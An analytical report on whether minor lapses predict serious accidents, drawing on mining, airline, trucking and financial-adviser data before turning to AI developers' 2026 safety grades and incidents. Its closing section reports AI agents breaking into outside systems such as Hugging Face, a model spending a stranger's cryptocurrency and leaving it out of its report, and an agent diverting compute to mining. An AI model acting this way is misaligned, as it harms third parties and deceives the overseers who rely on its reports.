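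They then correlated this risk with each airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, −1 that one fell steadily as the other rose, and 0 that they had no consistent relationship. Officially, an accident involves a serious injury, a death or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident is a less serious event. "Serious accidents" exclude turbulence accidents, other minor accidents in flight and accidents on the ground near the gate.

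| Non-fatal events | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Passengers on airlines with more non-fatal events thus had a slightly lower risk of death. Barnett (1997) had earlier pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?* that each removal of minor events made the count a worse guide to danger, though it ought to have made it a better one.

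These correlations are weak evidence because very few airlines were large enough to include. If non-fatal events had nothing to do with deaths, a sample of ten airlines would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about a third of the time. One crash could also change the results substantially. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of research on the data held by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warns against taking the negative relationship literally.

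### Fatal crashes as a measure of safety

To show that non-fatal events predict which airlines are dangerous, a researcher first needs to know which ones are. Barnett and Wang found that they could not learn this from the record of fatal crashes. They looked at the long-established national airlines from 1987 to 1996, a slightly different group over a longer period. These airlines had 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights. USAir operated 19 per cent of the flights but had more than half of the losses, with each accident weighted by the share of passengers who died.

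Barnett and Wang then supposed that all the airlines were equally safe, so that an airline's chance of having any given fatal accident equalled its share of the flights. In that case, there was an 11 per cent chance that the unluckiest airline would have had as large a share of the losses as USAir. Researchers usually reject chance as an explanation only when this figure is below 5 per cent.

Records from other years also suggest that the differences between airlines were due to chance. From 1987 to 1996, USAir's risk per flight was about five times that of the other established airlines. In the ten years before that, it was about a fifth of theirs. From 1997 to February 2000, USAir had no deaths on its domestic flights, while American Airlines, which had gone a decade without any, had a fatal accident.

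The FAA review describes the same instability in rankings of eight major airlines over three overlapping decades. A different airline came first each time, and each of the three was in the bottom half of the other two rankings.

None of this proves that the airlines were equally safe. Barnett and Wang point out that an airline that averages one fatal accident a decade has a 37 per cent chance of getting through any given decade without one. By the same reasoning, a second airline that flies just as much but is twice as dangerous has about a 39 per cent chance of ending the decade with no more fatal accidents than the safer one. A researcher who checked the two airlines' incident reports against their crashes would often wrongly conclude that a valid warning sign had failed.

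Barnett and Wang go somewhat too far when they say that data on non-fatal events are unhelpful for measuring current safety. Their figures show that nobody should rank major airlines by their incidents, but there were too few fatal crashes to rule out that incidents contain some information about safety.

### Reporting and learning

The negative correlations are most likely due to chance, but another possibility is that safer airlines report more of their incidents. Suppose a careful airline has six incidents per 100,000 flights and reports 80 per cent of them, while a careless one has ten and reports 30 per cent. The official record would then show 4.8 incidents for the careful airline and 3 for the careless one, making the careful airline look worse.

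Changes over time suggest that reporting affects the figures. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported accidents and incidents at major American airlines doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds. Flying may have become safer despite more mishaps, but it seems at least as likely that airlines became more willing to report them. Incident counts that AI developers publish about themselves are hard to interpret for the same reason.

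However, unequal reporting does not explain the differences between airlines very well. An airline has some discretion over whether to report a minor incident, but it can hardly conceal an accident that wrecks an aircraft or puts people in hospital. If the negative correlation arose because safer airlines report more fully, it should be strongest for incidents and weakest for serious accidents, but Barnett and Wang found the reverse.

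Airlines might also learn from their narrow escapes. This would fit the order of the correlations better, since a serious accident is harder to ignore than a minor incident. In a 2016 study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Companies may therefore learn least from the small, unalarming lapses that people hope to use as early warnings.

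But learning takes time, and Barnett and Wang counted deaths and non-fatal events over the same six years. Some of the deaths must have come before the non-fatal events that the airline was supposed to learn from. Testing this explanation would require comparing non-fatal events in one period with deaths in the next, as Yorio and Moore did for mines.

### Aviation studies that found a link

Some research on airlines has linked lesser failings to accidents. The FAA review cites a 1988 study by the consultancy GRA, which compared accident rates with rates of enforcement actions (official penalties for breaking the rules). Among smaller national and regional airlines, those with more enforcement actions also had more accidents. There was no such link among the major airlines, and no link between incidents and accidents in any group.

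GRA's finding is more relevant to the question about AI developers than Barnett and Wang's, because enforcement actions respond to broken rules. But it was unclear whether the enforcement actions or the accidents came first. If regulators look harder at an airline after a crash, its accidents may explain its record of lapses.

Government studies in 1996 found that airlines founded after deregulation had higher rates of both accidents and incidents than established ones. This suggests that small and large events can be correlated when researchers compare broad groups of airlines instead of individual ones, although experts disputed how the studies had grouped them. Barnett and Wang, who counted only accidents that killed passengers, found no significant difference between new and established jet airlines from 1987 to 1996.

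Even near misses that closely resemble accidents can be poor predictors of them. A 1990 FAA analysis found that near-collisions in the air were more common where airports were busier, but had no significant relationship with actual collisions.

### Why mines and airlines might differ

The mining study found a modest link between serious injuries and later deaths, and the study of major airlines found none. These results may not conflict, because Yorio and Moore had data on 668 fatal mine-years, while Barnett and Wang had only a handful of fatal crashes. If Yorio and Moore had followed only ten average mines for six years, they would have had about a one-in-six chance of seeing at least one fatal year. Frontier AI developers are closer in number to the airlines than to the mines.

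Mines also vary more than major airlines do. A gravel pit and a deep coal mine have little in common, while large airlines fly similar aircraft under the same federal rules. If the companies in a group are almost equally safe, even a good warning sign can do little to distinguish them. Larger differences in safety within aviation are visible in the death records. From 1987 to 1996, American commuter airlines using propeller aircraft had a risk of death of about one in 2 million flights, against one in 7 million for domestic jets. If the two had been equally safe, there would have been only a 1 per cent chance of records this uneven.

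Some of those differences come from where an airline flies. On routes between rich and developing countries, airlines from both had a risk of about one in 600,000 flights. On international routes within the rich world, the risk was one in 5 million. An airline from a rich country could therefore end up with a worse record by opening new routes, without changing how it trained its crews or maintained its aircraft. Adjusting for the number of flights would not remove this effect, just as adjusting for hours worked does not account for the difference between a gravel pit and a coal mine.

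How people die probably matters too. Most mining deaths come from accidents with one victim, and a few inches can determine whether a worker caught in a machine loses a hand or dies. An airliner has two pilots, duplicate systems and air traffic controllers watching it, so a crash usually requires several protections to fail together. An ordinary aviation incident may show only that one protection failed and the others worked.

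Yorio and Moore also studied individual mines, while Barnett and Wang studied whole companies. If a company owns one dangerous mine and twenty safe ones, a serious injury at the dangerous mine is a reason to worry about that mine but not the other twenty.

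## Violation records as predictors of truck crashes and repeat misconduct

Trucking is one of the few industries in which researchers can compare the safety records of hundreds of thousands of companies. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees more than 500,000 American companies that run trucks or buses, which it calls carriers. It can't visit them all, so in 2010 it began scoring carriers nationwide on the violations inspectors find at the roadside and warning those with bad scores. People who forecast trouble at AI developers reason similarly when they use small lapses to predict which companies will have accidents.

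### From roadside violations to a company score

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, rebuilt the scoring method to test it. According to GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), FMCSA sorted about 800 possible violations into six categories, such as unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and hours of service (how long drivers work without rest). A seventh measure covered past crashes. Each violation from the previous two years received a severity weight, from 1 for illegal parking to 10 for reckless driving, and recent violations counted for more than old ones. According to FMCSA's *Intro to SMS* (2013), the agency also capped the total from any single inspection so that one bad inspection could not dominate a carrier's record.

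FMCSA then divided the weighted total by the carrier's exposure. For most categories this was the number of inspections, and for unsafe driving and crashes it was the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage. Finally, it ranked each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, and gave it a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 was the worst.

A carrier that passed the threshold in a category could expect a warning letter or an investigation. The threshold for unsafe driving was usually 65. FMCSA called a carrier "high risk" if it passed four thresholds, or if it scored at least 85 for unsafe driving, hours of service or past crashes and also passed the threshold in one other category.

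### What happened to the flagged carriers

GAO applied FMCSA's scoring method to nearly 315,000 carriers, using violations from December 2007 to December 2009, and then counted their crashes over the next 18 months. Only about 89,000 carriers had enough data for a score in any category. The method labelled 7,201 of them high risk, and 39 per cent of those crashed while the other 4,393 did not.

GAO also tried an alternative that scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. Of the 6,007 carriers it labelled high risk, 67 per cent crashed. The table gives the percentage of scored carriers that crashed, for those above the threshold ("flagged") and those below it.

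| | FMCSA's method, flagged | FMCSA's method, not flagged | GAO's alternative, flagged | GAO's alternative, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving | 38% | 59% | 80% | 47% |
| Hours of service | 29% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| Driver fitness | 50% | 70% | 43% | 54% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 10% | 55% | 63% | 51% |
| Vehicle maintenance | 30% | 39% | 51% | 62% |
| Hazardous materials | 61% | 77% | 69% | 72% |
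| Past crashes | 54% | 77% | 82% | 67% |
| High risk overall | 39% | 32% | 67% | 45% |

FMCSA's method classed as high-risk 9.8 per cent of the scored carriers that crashed and 7.3 per cent of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, the same as for an out-of-service defect on a single truck in Washington State. Under GAO's alternative method, the ratio is 2.2.

Part of the improvement from 39 to 67 per cent arises because the alternative leaves out most small carriers. Large carriers crash more often simply because they have more trucks on the road. Of all the carriers the alternative scored, 48 per cent crashed, compared with 32 per cent under FMCSA's method. If the likelihood ratio had stayed at 1.3, about 56 per cent of the alternative's high-risk carriers would have crashed.

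In each of the seven categories, the carriers that FMCSA's method flagged were less likely to crash than those it did not flag. Fleet size explains most of this too. GAO's figures imply that carriers flagged for unsafe driving averaged about 20 vehicles, while the others averaged about 92. The flagged carriers had about twice as many crashes per 100 vehicles, 7.1 compared with 3.6.

Driver fitness, which covers matters such as training, medical qualifications and command of English, is different. Carriers flagged for it had fewer crashes under both methods, even per vehicle, so treating these violations as a warning would have singled out the safer group.

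Having enough data to be scored was a better predictor of a carrier crashing than the score itself. The 225,545 carriers without a score had about 17,000 crashes between them, so at most 7.5 per cent of them crashed, compared with 32 per cent of those with a score. Size is again the likely reason, since larger carriers get more inspections.

### How thin data produce false alarms

Most trucking companies are small. In GAO's data, 40 per cent had a single vehicle, and 93 per cent had 20 or fewer. A single violation can move a rarely inspected carrier from a good violation rate to a bad one. One extra violation raises the rate of a carrier with five inspections by 0.2 violations per inspection, but that of a carrier with 100 inspections by only 0.01.

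Suppose all carriers are equally careful, and each has a one-in-five chance of a violation at any inspection. About 26 per cent of carriers with five inspections will have violations at two or more of them, which is at least twice their true rate. Fewer than one in 100,000 carriers with 100 inspections will have a rate that high. A list of the carriers with the worst rates would therefore consist almost entirely of those with few inspections.

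GAO found this pattern in the real scores. For hours of service, 91 per cent of scored carriers with three or four inspections exceeded the threshold, compared with 32 per cent of those with more than 2,000 inspections. For unsafe driving, 96.2 per cent of scored carriers with one vehicle exceeded it, compared with 19.6 per cent of those with 20 vehicles and none of those with more than 10,000.

The figure of 96.2 per cent also comes from a form of selecting on the outcome. FMCSA gave a carrier an unsafe-driving score only after three inspections had found such violations. One-truck carriers with clean records were therefore never ranked, and those with three bad inspections had a very high rate per vehicle. FMCSA replied that the high figure was to be expected, since these carriers had broken the rules several times despite spending little time on the road. That is reasonable, and only 1.4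 per cent of one-truck carriers were labelled high-risk, against 7.4 per cent of carriers with between 1,001 and 10,000 vehicles. But GAO is also right that one more violation, however trivial, could move a carrier from having too little data for a score to being a priority for enforcement.

Statisticians have a remedy for thin data, called empirical Bayes estimation. It combines a company's own record with the industry average, and gives the company's record more weight as it grows. GAO applied it to crashes, and its published estimates closely fit this formula:

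estimated crashes per vehicle = (crashes + 0.8) ÷ (vehicles + 16)

This is the same as giving every carrier 16 extra vehicles with an average record. A carrier with one truck and five crashes has a raw rate of five crashes per vehicle, but its estimated rate is about a third of a crash per vehicle. With 100 trucks and five crashes, the raw and estimated rates are both about 0.05. A one-truck carrier without any crashes also gets an estimate of about 0.05 instead of an implausible zero. The estimates can still be far off. For the carrier with one truck and five crashes, the true rate could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice as high.

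Sparse data also make it hard to learn which violations predict crashes. GAO examined about 750 regulations and found that 593 of them had each been violated by fewer than 1 per cent of carriers over two years, too few to test. It tested violations of the other 160 or so in 24 statistical models of later crashes. Only 13 kinds of violation helped to predict crashes in at least half of the models, and only speeding and driving without a seat belt did so in all 24.

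Unlike speeding, driving without a seat belt does not make a driver more likely to crash. The violation probably reflects the driver's attitude, or how closely the company supervises its drivers. This supports the idea that a small lapse can reveal wider carelessness, although the seat belt rule is just one of about 160.

Even so, all the violations together improved predictions only slightly. GAO built a model that used only a carrier's size, its type of truck and whether it had crashed before. Given one carrier that later crashed and one that did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the one that crashed about 75 per cent of the time. Adding violations raised this to 77 per cent, and from 80 to 82 per cent for carriers with more than 20 vehicles. GAO tested the models on carriers it had not used to build them, so the results should be a fair guide to how well violations predict crashes.

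### A dangerous group and its members

Two days after GAO published its findings, FMCSA released a study by a research centre in its own department that reached a much more favourable conclusion. The Volpe Center's *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014) used the same basic design, comparing past scores with later crashes for 278,318 carriers. The 43,042 carriers that the system would have picked for a warning or investigation had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles over 18 months, 79 per cent more than the 2.69 for the rest.

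Crash rates also rose with the number of categories in which a carrier was flagged, from 4.26 per 100 vehicles for one category to 7.17 for five or more. The system seemed to work even for the small carriers GAO worried about. Among carriers with five or fewer vehicles, the flagged group's crash rate was 137 per cent higher than that of the others, compared with 60 per cent higher among carriers with more than 500. The scores of small carriers would not have produced so large a gap if they were pure noise.

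The two studies are consistent because the Volpe Center measured crashes per vehicle across a whole group, while GAO looked at how many individual companies had a crash. The 24,647 small carriers that the Volpe Center counted as flagged had 4,336 crashes between them, so at least 82 per cent had none. At the group's crash rate, a flagged company with one truck has about a 7 per cent chance of a crash in 18 months, compared with about 3 per cent for a similar company that was not flagged.

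A flagged carrier that does not crash is therefore not necessarily a false alarm. In *Limitations and Uses of Safety Measurement System Data* (2015), FMCSA calls it "incorrect and irresponsible" to assume that a carrier without a crash in a limited period has no crash risk. The agency also objects that GAO's minimum of 20 inspections or vehicles would leave 90 per cent of the industry without a score. A carrier whose drivers were caught texting at eight of ten inspections would escape attention until it had ten more. Requiring 20 inspections would also cut the number of carriers picked for intervention from 40,669 to 12,871, while the group's crash rate would stay at about 4.8 per 100 vehicles.

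FMCSA says that predicting the crash rates of individual carriers is "not the goal of the system". Group averages are enough for deciding where to send warning letters, because a letter to a safe company does little harm. But GAO found that the Department of Defense, insurers and freight shippers were using the scores to judge individual companies. The Department had written them into its criteria for choosing who carries hazardous munitions. FMCSA also planned to use much of the same data to decide whether a company was fit to operate, so an error could close a safe business.

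In earlier research that GAO reviewed, scores predicted crash rates better for groups of carriers than for individual ones. The University of Michigan pooled several hundred carriers at each score and found that flagged groups had up to 5.4 times the crash rate of the others. When it analysed carriers individually, those flagged for unsafe driving or poor maintenance had between 1.1 and 1.8 times the average crash rate of carriers that were not. In two other studies, scores explained at most about 7 per cent of the variation in crash rates among carriers. Some of the gap between group and individual results would exist with any score, because luck plays a large part in which trucks crash, but an outsider judging one company can't average that luck out.

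The U.S. Department of Transportation's press office confused the crash rate of the group with the rates of individual carriers. It announced that "79 percent of the carriers" flagged in at least one category had higher crash rates than those not flagged. The Volpe Center had found that the crash rate of the flagged group as a whole was 79 per cent higher. The claim about individual carriers can't be true, because at least 24,391 flagged carriers with 15 or fewer vehicles, or 57 per cent of all flagged carriers, had no crashes. The trade magazine FleetOwner repeated the mistake. It also reported a useful objection from Kristen Monaco, one of the study's peer reviewers, that the study did not test whether the interventions reduced crashes.

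### How the scoring has changed

FMCSA did not accept GAO's recommendation to revise its method, and GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015) reports that FMCSA had taken no action a year later. That December, Congress made the agency hide freight carriers' percentiles from the public and commissioned a review from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

The National Academies' reviewers broadly defended the approach but asked for better data on crashes and miles driven (*New Report Finds FMCSA’s Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound*, 2017). They also proposed that FMCSA replace its hand-picked weights with a statistical model that estimates a carrier's underlying safety from the pattern of its violations. The agency tried such a model and decided it was too complicated.

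In November 2024 FMCSA announced a simpler revision that would combine more than 900 violations into 116 groups, so that variants of the same fault would no longer be counted separately. Severity weights would be 1 or 2 instead of running from 1 to 10. A carrier's percentile would change gradually as it had more inspections, whereas before it could jump when the carrier moved into a different peer group. These changes address some of GAO's complaints, particularly that nobody could check the severity weights against crashes. They don't provide more evidence about carriers with few inspections, such as a one-truck company that inspectors have stopped four times.

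### Advisers who offend again

Past misconduct might predict future misconduct better than past violations predict truck crashes, because misconduct depends much more on the person who commits it, while crashes depend partly on weather, traffic and other drivers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested whether past misconduct predicts further misconduct, using data on everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a regulator had punished the adviser or a customer's complaint had ended in a settlement.

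About 7 per cent of advisers had such a record, and in any one year they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The gap remained when Egan, Matvos and Seru compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time, so differences between firms or in how strictly regions are regulated do not fully explain it.

A likelihood ratio of about 5 is well above the 1.3 and 2.2 for high-risk trucking companies. But only about 0.6 per cent of all advisers commit misconduct in a given year, so the risk for an adviser with a record is still only around 3 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of those with a record had not reoffended by the time the data ended. If the 7 per cent of advisers with records offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35 per cent of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records account for the other 65 per cent.

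The share who never reoffend is somewhat misleading, and could be too high or too low. Some advisers with one offence will commit another after 2015, or have committed others that nobody caught. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, and many of them leave the industry and can no longer add to their records. Those who stay may attract closer attention from employers and regulators, in which case part of the fivefold difference comes from unequal detection.

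### Does misconduct predict better than minor violations?

These figures suggest that it does, but the two kinds of record also differ in severity. An adviser whose customer won a settlement, typically about $40,000 in the study, has already done real harm. Such misconduct is more like a crash than a faulty brake light, so some of the difference may come from comparing serious events with trivial ones.

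The trucking data offer a partial check, because FMCSA scored carriers on past crashes as well as on violations. Under GAO's alternative, carriers flagged for past crashes had 3.1 times the crash rate per vehicle of the other scored carriers. The ratio was 3.5 for carriers flagged for unsafe driving, 2.0 for hours of service and 1.7 for vehicle maintenance. Unsafe-driving violations such as speeding thus predicted crashes about as well as earlier crashes did. Violations seem to predict crashes better the closer they are to the behaviour that causes the harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

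A financial adviser who cheats one customer faces the same temptation with the next, while a truck's missing inspection sticker has much less in common with a collision. By the same reasoning, a company's broken safety promise should be a better predictor of another broken promise than of an accident.

### From individual offenders to companies

An adviser with a record remains the same person after moving to a new firm, but a company can replace its managers, staff and business within a few years, so it may have much less in common with the company that committed the earlier offence. A company's conduct will persist only if its causes do, such as the people in charge, the way it pays them or the product it sells.

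A company's habits can survive through its hiring. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that firms employing many advisers with misconduct records were more likely to hire advisers whom other firms had dismissed for misconduct. At some large firms more than 15 per cent of advisers had a record, while at others fewer than 1 per cent did. Almost every large firm has employed an offender, just as almost every large fleet has a defective truck, so firms can be told apart by the share of advisers with records but not by whether they have ever employed one.

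The classic studies of corporate offending have the same difficulty with large companies. For *White Collar Crime* (1949), the sociologist Edwin Sutherland searched for decisions by courts and regulators against 70 of the largest American manufacturing, mining and retail corporations. He found 980, an average of 14 each, and every corporation had at least one.

Large manufacturers can have very different violation records over a two-year period. Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, in *Corporate Crime* (1980), examined federal enforcement actions against the 477 largest publicly owned manufacturers in the United States during 1975 and 1976. The violations included unsafe products and workplaces, pollution and price-fixing. About 300 of the companies faced at least one action, and 200 faced several. Thirty-eight companies, 8 per cent of the 477, accounted for 52 per cent of the violations, an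 average of 23.5 each.

About 177 of the 477 companies had no violations, whereas we would expect only about 13 if violations had occurred at random, so repeated violations were clearly concentrated in certain companies. Those companies weren't necessarily unusually careless. Large corporations have more plants to inspect, and oil, car and drug companies, which were among the most frequent violators, have more rules to break. One bad inspection can also produce many violations at once. Clinard and Yeager's count covers only two years, so we can't tell from it whether companies with violations in one period committed more in the next. The more recent data on American factories are better on this point, since repeated violations, though not isolated ones, were linked to higher accident rates later on.

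In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10 and 20 per cent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. To judge whether a record predicts misconduct, we also need to know how many comparable companies had one. If 2 per cent had an earlier settlement, the likelihood ratio would be between 5 and 10, at least as high as for financial advisers. If 10 per cent did, it would be between 1 and 2. Prosecutors may also look harder at a company they already know.

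Companies can lose their violation records in ways that people can't. GAO describes "chameleon" carriers, trucking companies that disguise their identity to escape enforcement. An honest merger or name change could also make a company appear in a database as a new firm with a clean record, even if the same managers were still running it.

The findings on individual advisers are therefore most relevant to a company when the same people still make the decisions and still gain from making them badly. A chief executive who broke an expensive promise last year and faces a similar choice this year is a fairly close parallel. A company whose former managers broke such a promise ten years ago is a much weaker one. Egan, Matvos and Seru's figure of five times the average risk comes from individual advisers, so it should not be applied directly to either case.

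## Lapses and incidents among AI developers so far

Nobody inspects every AI developer and records the rules it has broken, as inspectors do for American mines. The closest substitute is research that compares what each company has published with what it promised, or with what good practice requires. Three groups have done this for many companies, not only the notorious ones.

### Shortfalls at every company

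In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

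A company that scored zero had not necessarily broken a promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate evidence from the company, and the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

But unpublished work is unlikely to explain every zero. Suppose each company had an even chance of having done each missing item without publishing it, independent of the others. OpenAI, with 5 missing items, would then have a 1 in 32 chance of having done everything. An average company, with 14 missing items, would have a chance of about 1 in 16,000. So all 16 companies probably fell short on at least one item, though perhaps on far fewer than their scores suggest.

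*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and no company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

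A vague framework is a weakness but not a lapse, because the company hasn't failed to do anything it said it would do. Most of the 12 companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". A company that promised only to consider a pause can think about it briefly and continue without breaking its promise, even though the same conduct would be a lapse at a company that promised to stop. Counting broken promises therefore favours companies that promise little or have no framework.

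The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their documents. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. It chose companies that were still investing in frontier models and whose models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard on 11 April, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept the Chinese developer DeepSeek although no DeepSeek model was then in the top ten.

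Until 3 June 2026, the Institute's staff collected company documents, test results, news reports and survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. On a scale up to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, roughly a C+, and the French developer Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. If they mark harshly, every company's grade will be too low, but the ranking may still be right. Mistral's objection, which is more relevant to the ranking, is that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly and leave customers to build their own safeguards.

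The index and Stelling and colleagues' study agree partly because the Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and also used SaferAI's evidence.

Every company in all three assessments fell short in some way. If every developer has a lapse on record, the likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that a developer had a lapse shouldn't change anybody's forecast. The same is true of safety incidents, at least as the Institute counts them, because its index lists at least one for each of the nine companies. Those incidents have little in common. Hackers stole Mistral's source code, while DeepSeek left a database of users' conversations open to anyone who found it.

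The number of indicators a company misses could still be informative, since a company that misses 26 may well be run differently from one that misses five. But these scores reflect how much a company publishes as well as how it behaves.

### What happened in 2026

The table lists each company's index score, any known cases of its models accessing outside systems without permission, and how the company behaved when safety was expensive.

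| Company and score | Models reached outside systems without authorisation | Conduct at costly thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.66 | Three models reached the systems of three organisations during hacking tests; a further incident became public in September | Dropped its pledge to pause on its own; lost a Pentagon contract over limits on military use; paused some training environments |
| OpenAI, 2.28 | Agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity | Weakened its pause pledge; paused some training in August and again in September; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
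| Google DeepMind, 2.01 | A case of the same general kind, less well documented | Weakened its pause pledge |
| Meta, 1.32 | A model broke into another company's systems during a hacking test | Weakened its pause pledge; delayed a model |
| Z.ai, 0.88 | No known case | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud, 0.87 | Borderline: an agent made an unauthorised outside connection during training | No published framework |
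| xAI, 0.65 | No known case | Published a framework, but no procedure ties its thresholds to release decisions |
| DeepSeek, 0.47 | No known case | No published framework |
| Mistral, 0.33 | No known case | No published framework |

OpenAI has by far the longest list of incidents. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, October 2026) describes OpenAI models that broke into live systems when asked only to look up public data. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

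California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

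After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched for similar incidents and found its own, and Meta confirmed one in early August. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) both list these three companies. Neither names Google, so the evidence for including Google in the table is weaker than for the other three.

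Alibaba is harder to classify. During training, one of its agents probed internal networks, connected to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected the activity, which Alibaba's researchers described in a 2025 paper that drew press attention in March 2026. There is no sign that the agent entered anyone else's systems, but a researcher who counted every unauthorised outside connection would still group Alibaba with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

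Most of these incidents did little lasting damage. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with hacking tests. The incidents fall between a lapse and a serious accident, so any study's results would depend on how it classified them. Three or four of the nine companies have already failed if a break-in counts as a failure, but none has if failure requires large-scale harm by an escaped agent. Under that stricter definition, the break-ins count as further lapses.

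### Pledges and pauses

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends partly on its lead over them. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

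Barkett and colleagues proposed that a drifting company would revise its policies in response to its competitors' moves, and these clauses make that official policy. The clauses could also be sensible, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies seldom publish a log of their changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can't easily tell a considered revision from a retreat.

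A study that counted only breaches of the policy in force at the time would record no failure at a company that had quietly dropped its most demanding commitment before it fell due. Counting every weakened pledge would catch that case, but only companies that made pledges can weaken them. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have clean records on this measure only because they have no published framework to weaken.

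In the month that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, it also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Its objections concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Together, these decisions show that the same company can keep one difficult commitment and abandon another, so neither decision alone is enough to characterize Anthropic.

In June the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The suspension is not evidence either way, because the company did not choose to accept that loss.

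OpenAI also made several costly decisions. In August it said that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

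OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by early December, so customers waited perhaps two months for a new flagship model. The delay was a real setback in such a competitive market, but a much smaller one than abandoning the product line would have been.

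Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's model was otherwise ready, and a company with a late product has an obvious reason to attribute the delay to safety.

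OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses came after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They are evidence of how the companies respond to an incident, and in American factories the response to a violation seemed more informative than the violation itself. The pauses are weaker evidence of whether either company would stop at a limit it had set in advance, when nothing had gone wrong yet and a competitor was about to release a model.

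### Why the best-graded companies have the incidents

The four companies with the best safety grades are also the four with disclosed break-ins. At face value, a good grade looks like a warning sign, much as non-fatal incidents seemed to indicate safety among American airlines.

The pattern is a little more interesting because the reviewers could not have changed any grade in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and the attack happened in July. But Anthropic's incidents went back to April, and the company disclosed them only at the end of July. If the reviewers had known about them, they might have given Anthropic a lower grade and weakened the pattern.

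The grades aren't counts of lapses, so the pattern doesn't show that companies with fewer lapses have more incidents. Reviewers gave credit for research, support for outside scientists and positions on regulation, among other things. A company could break its own rules often and still get a good grade for publishing them in detail.

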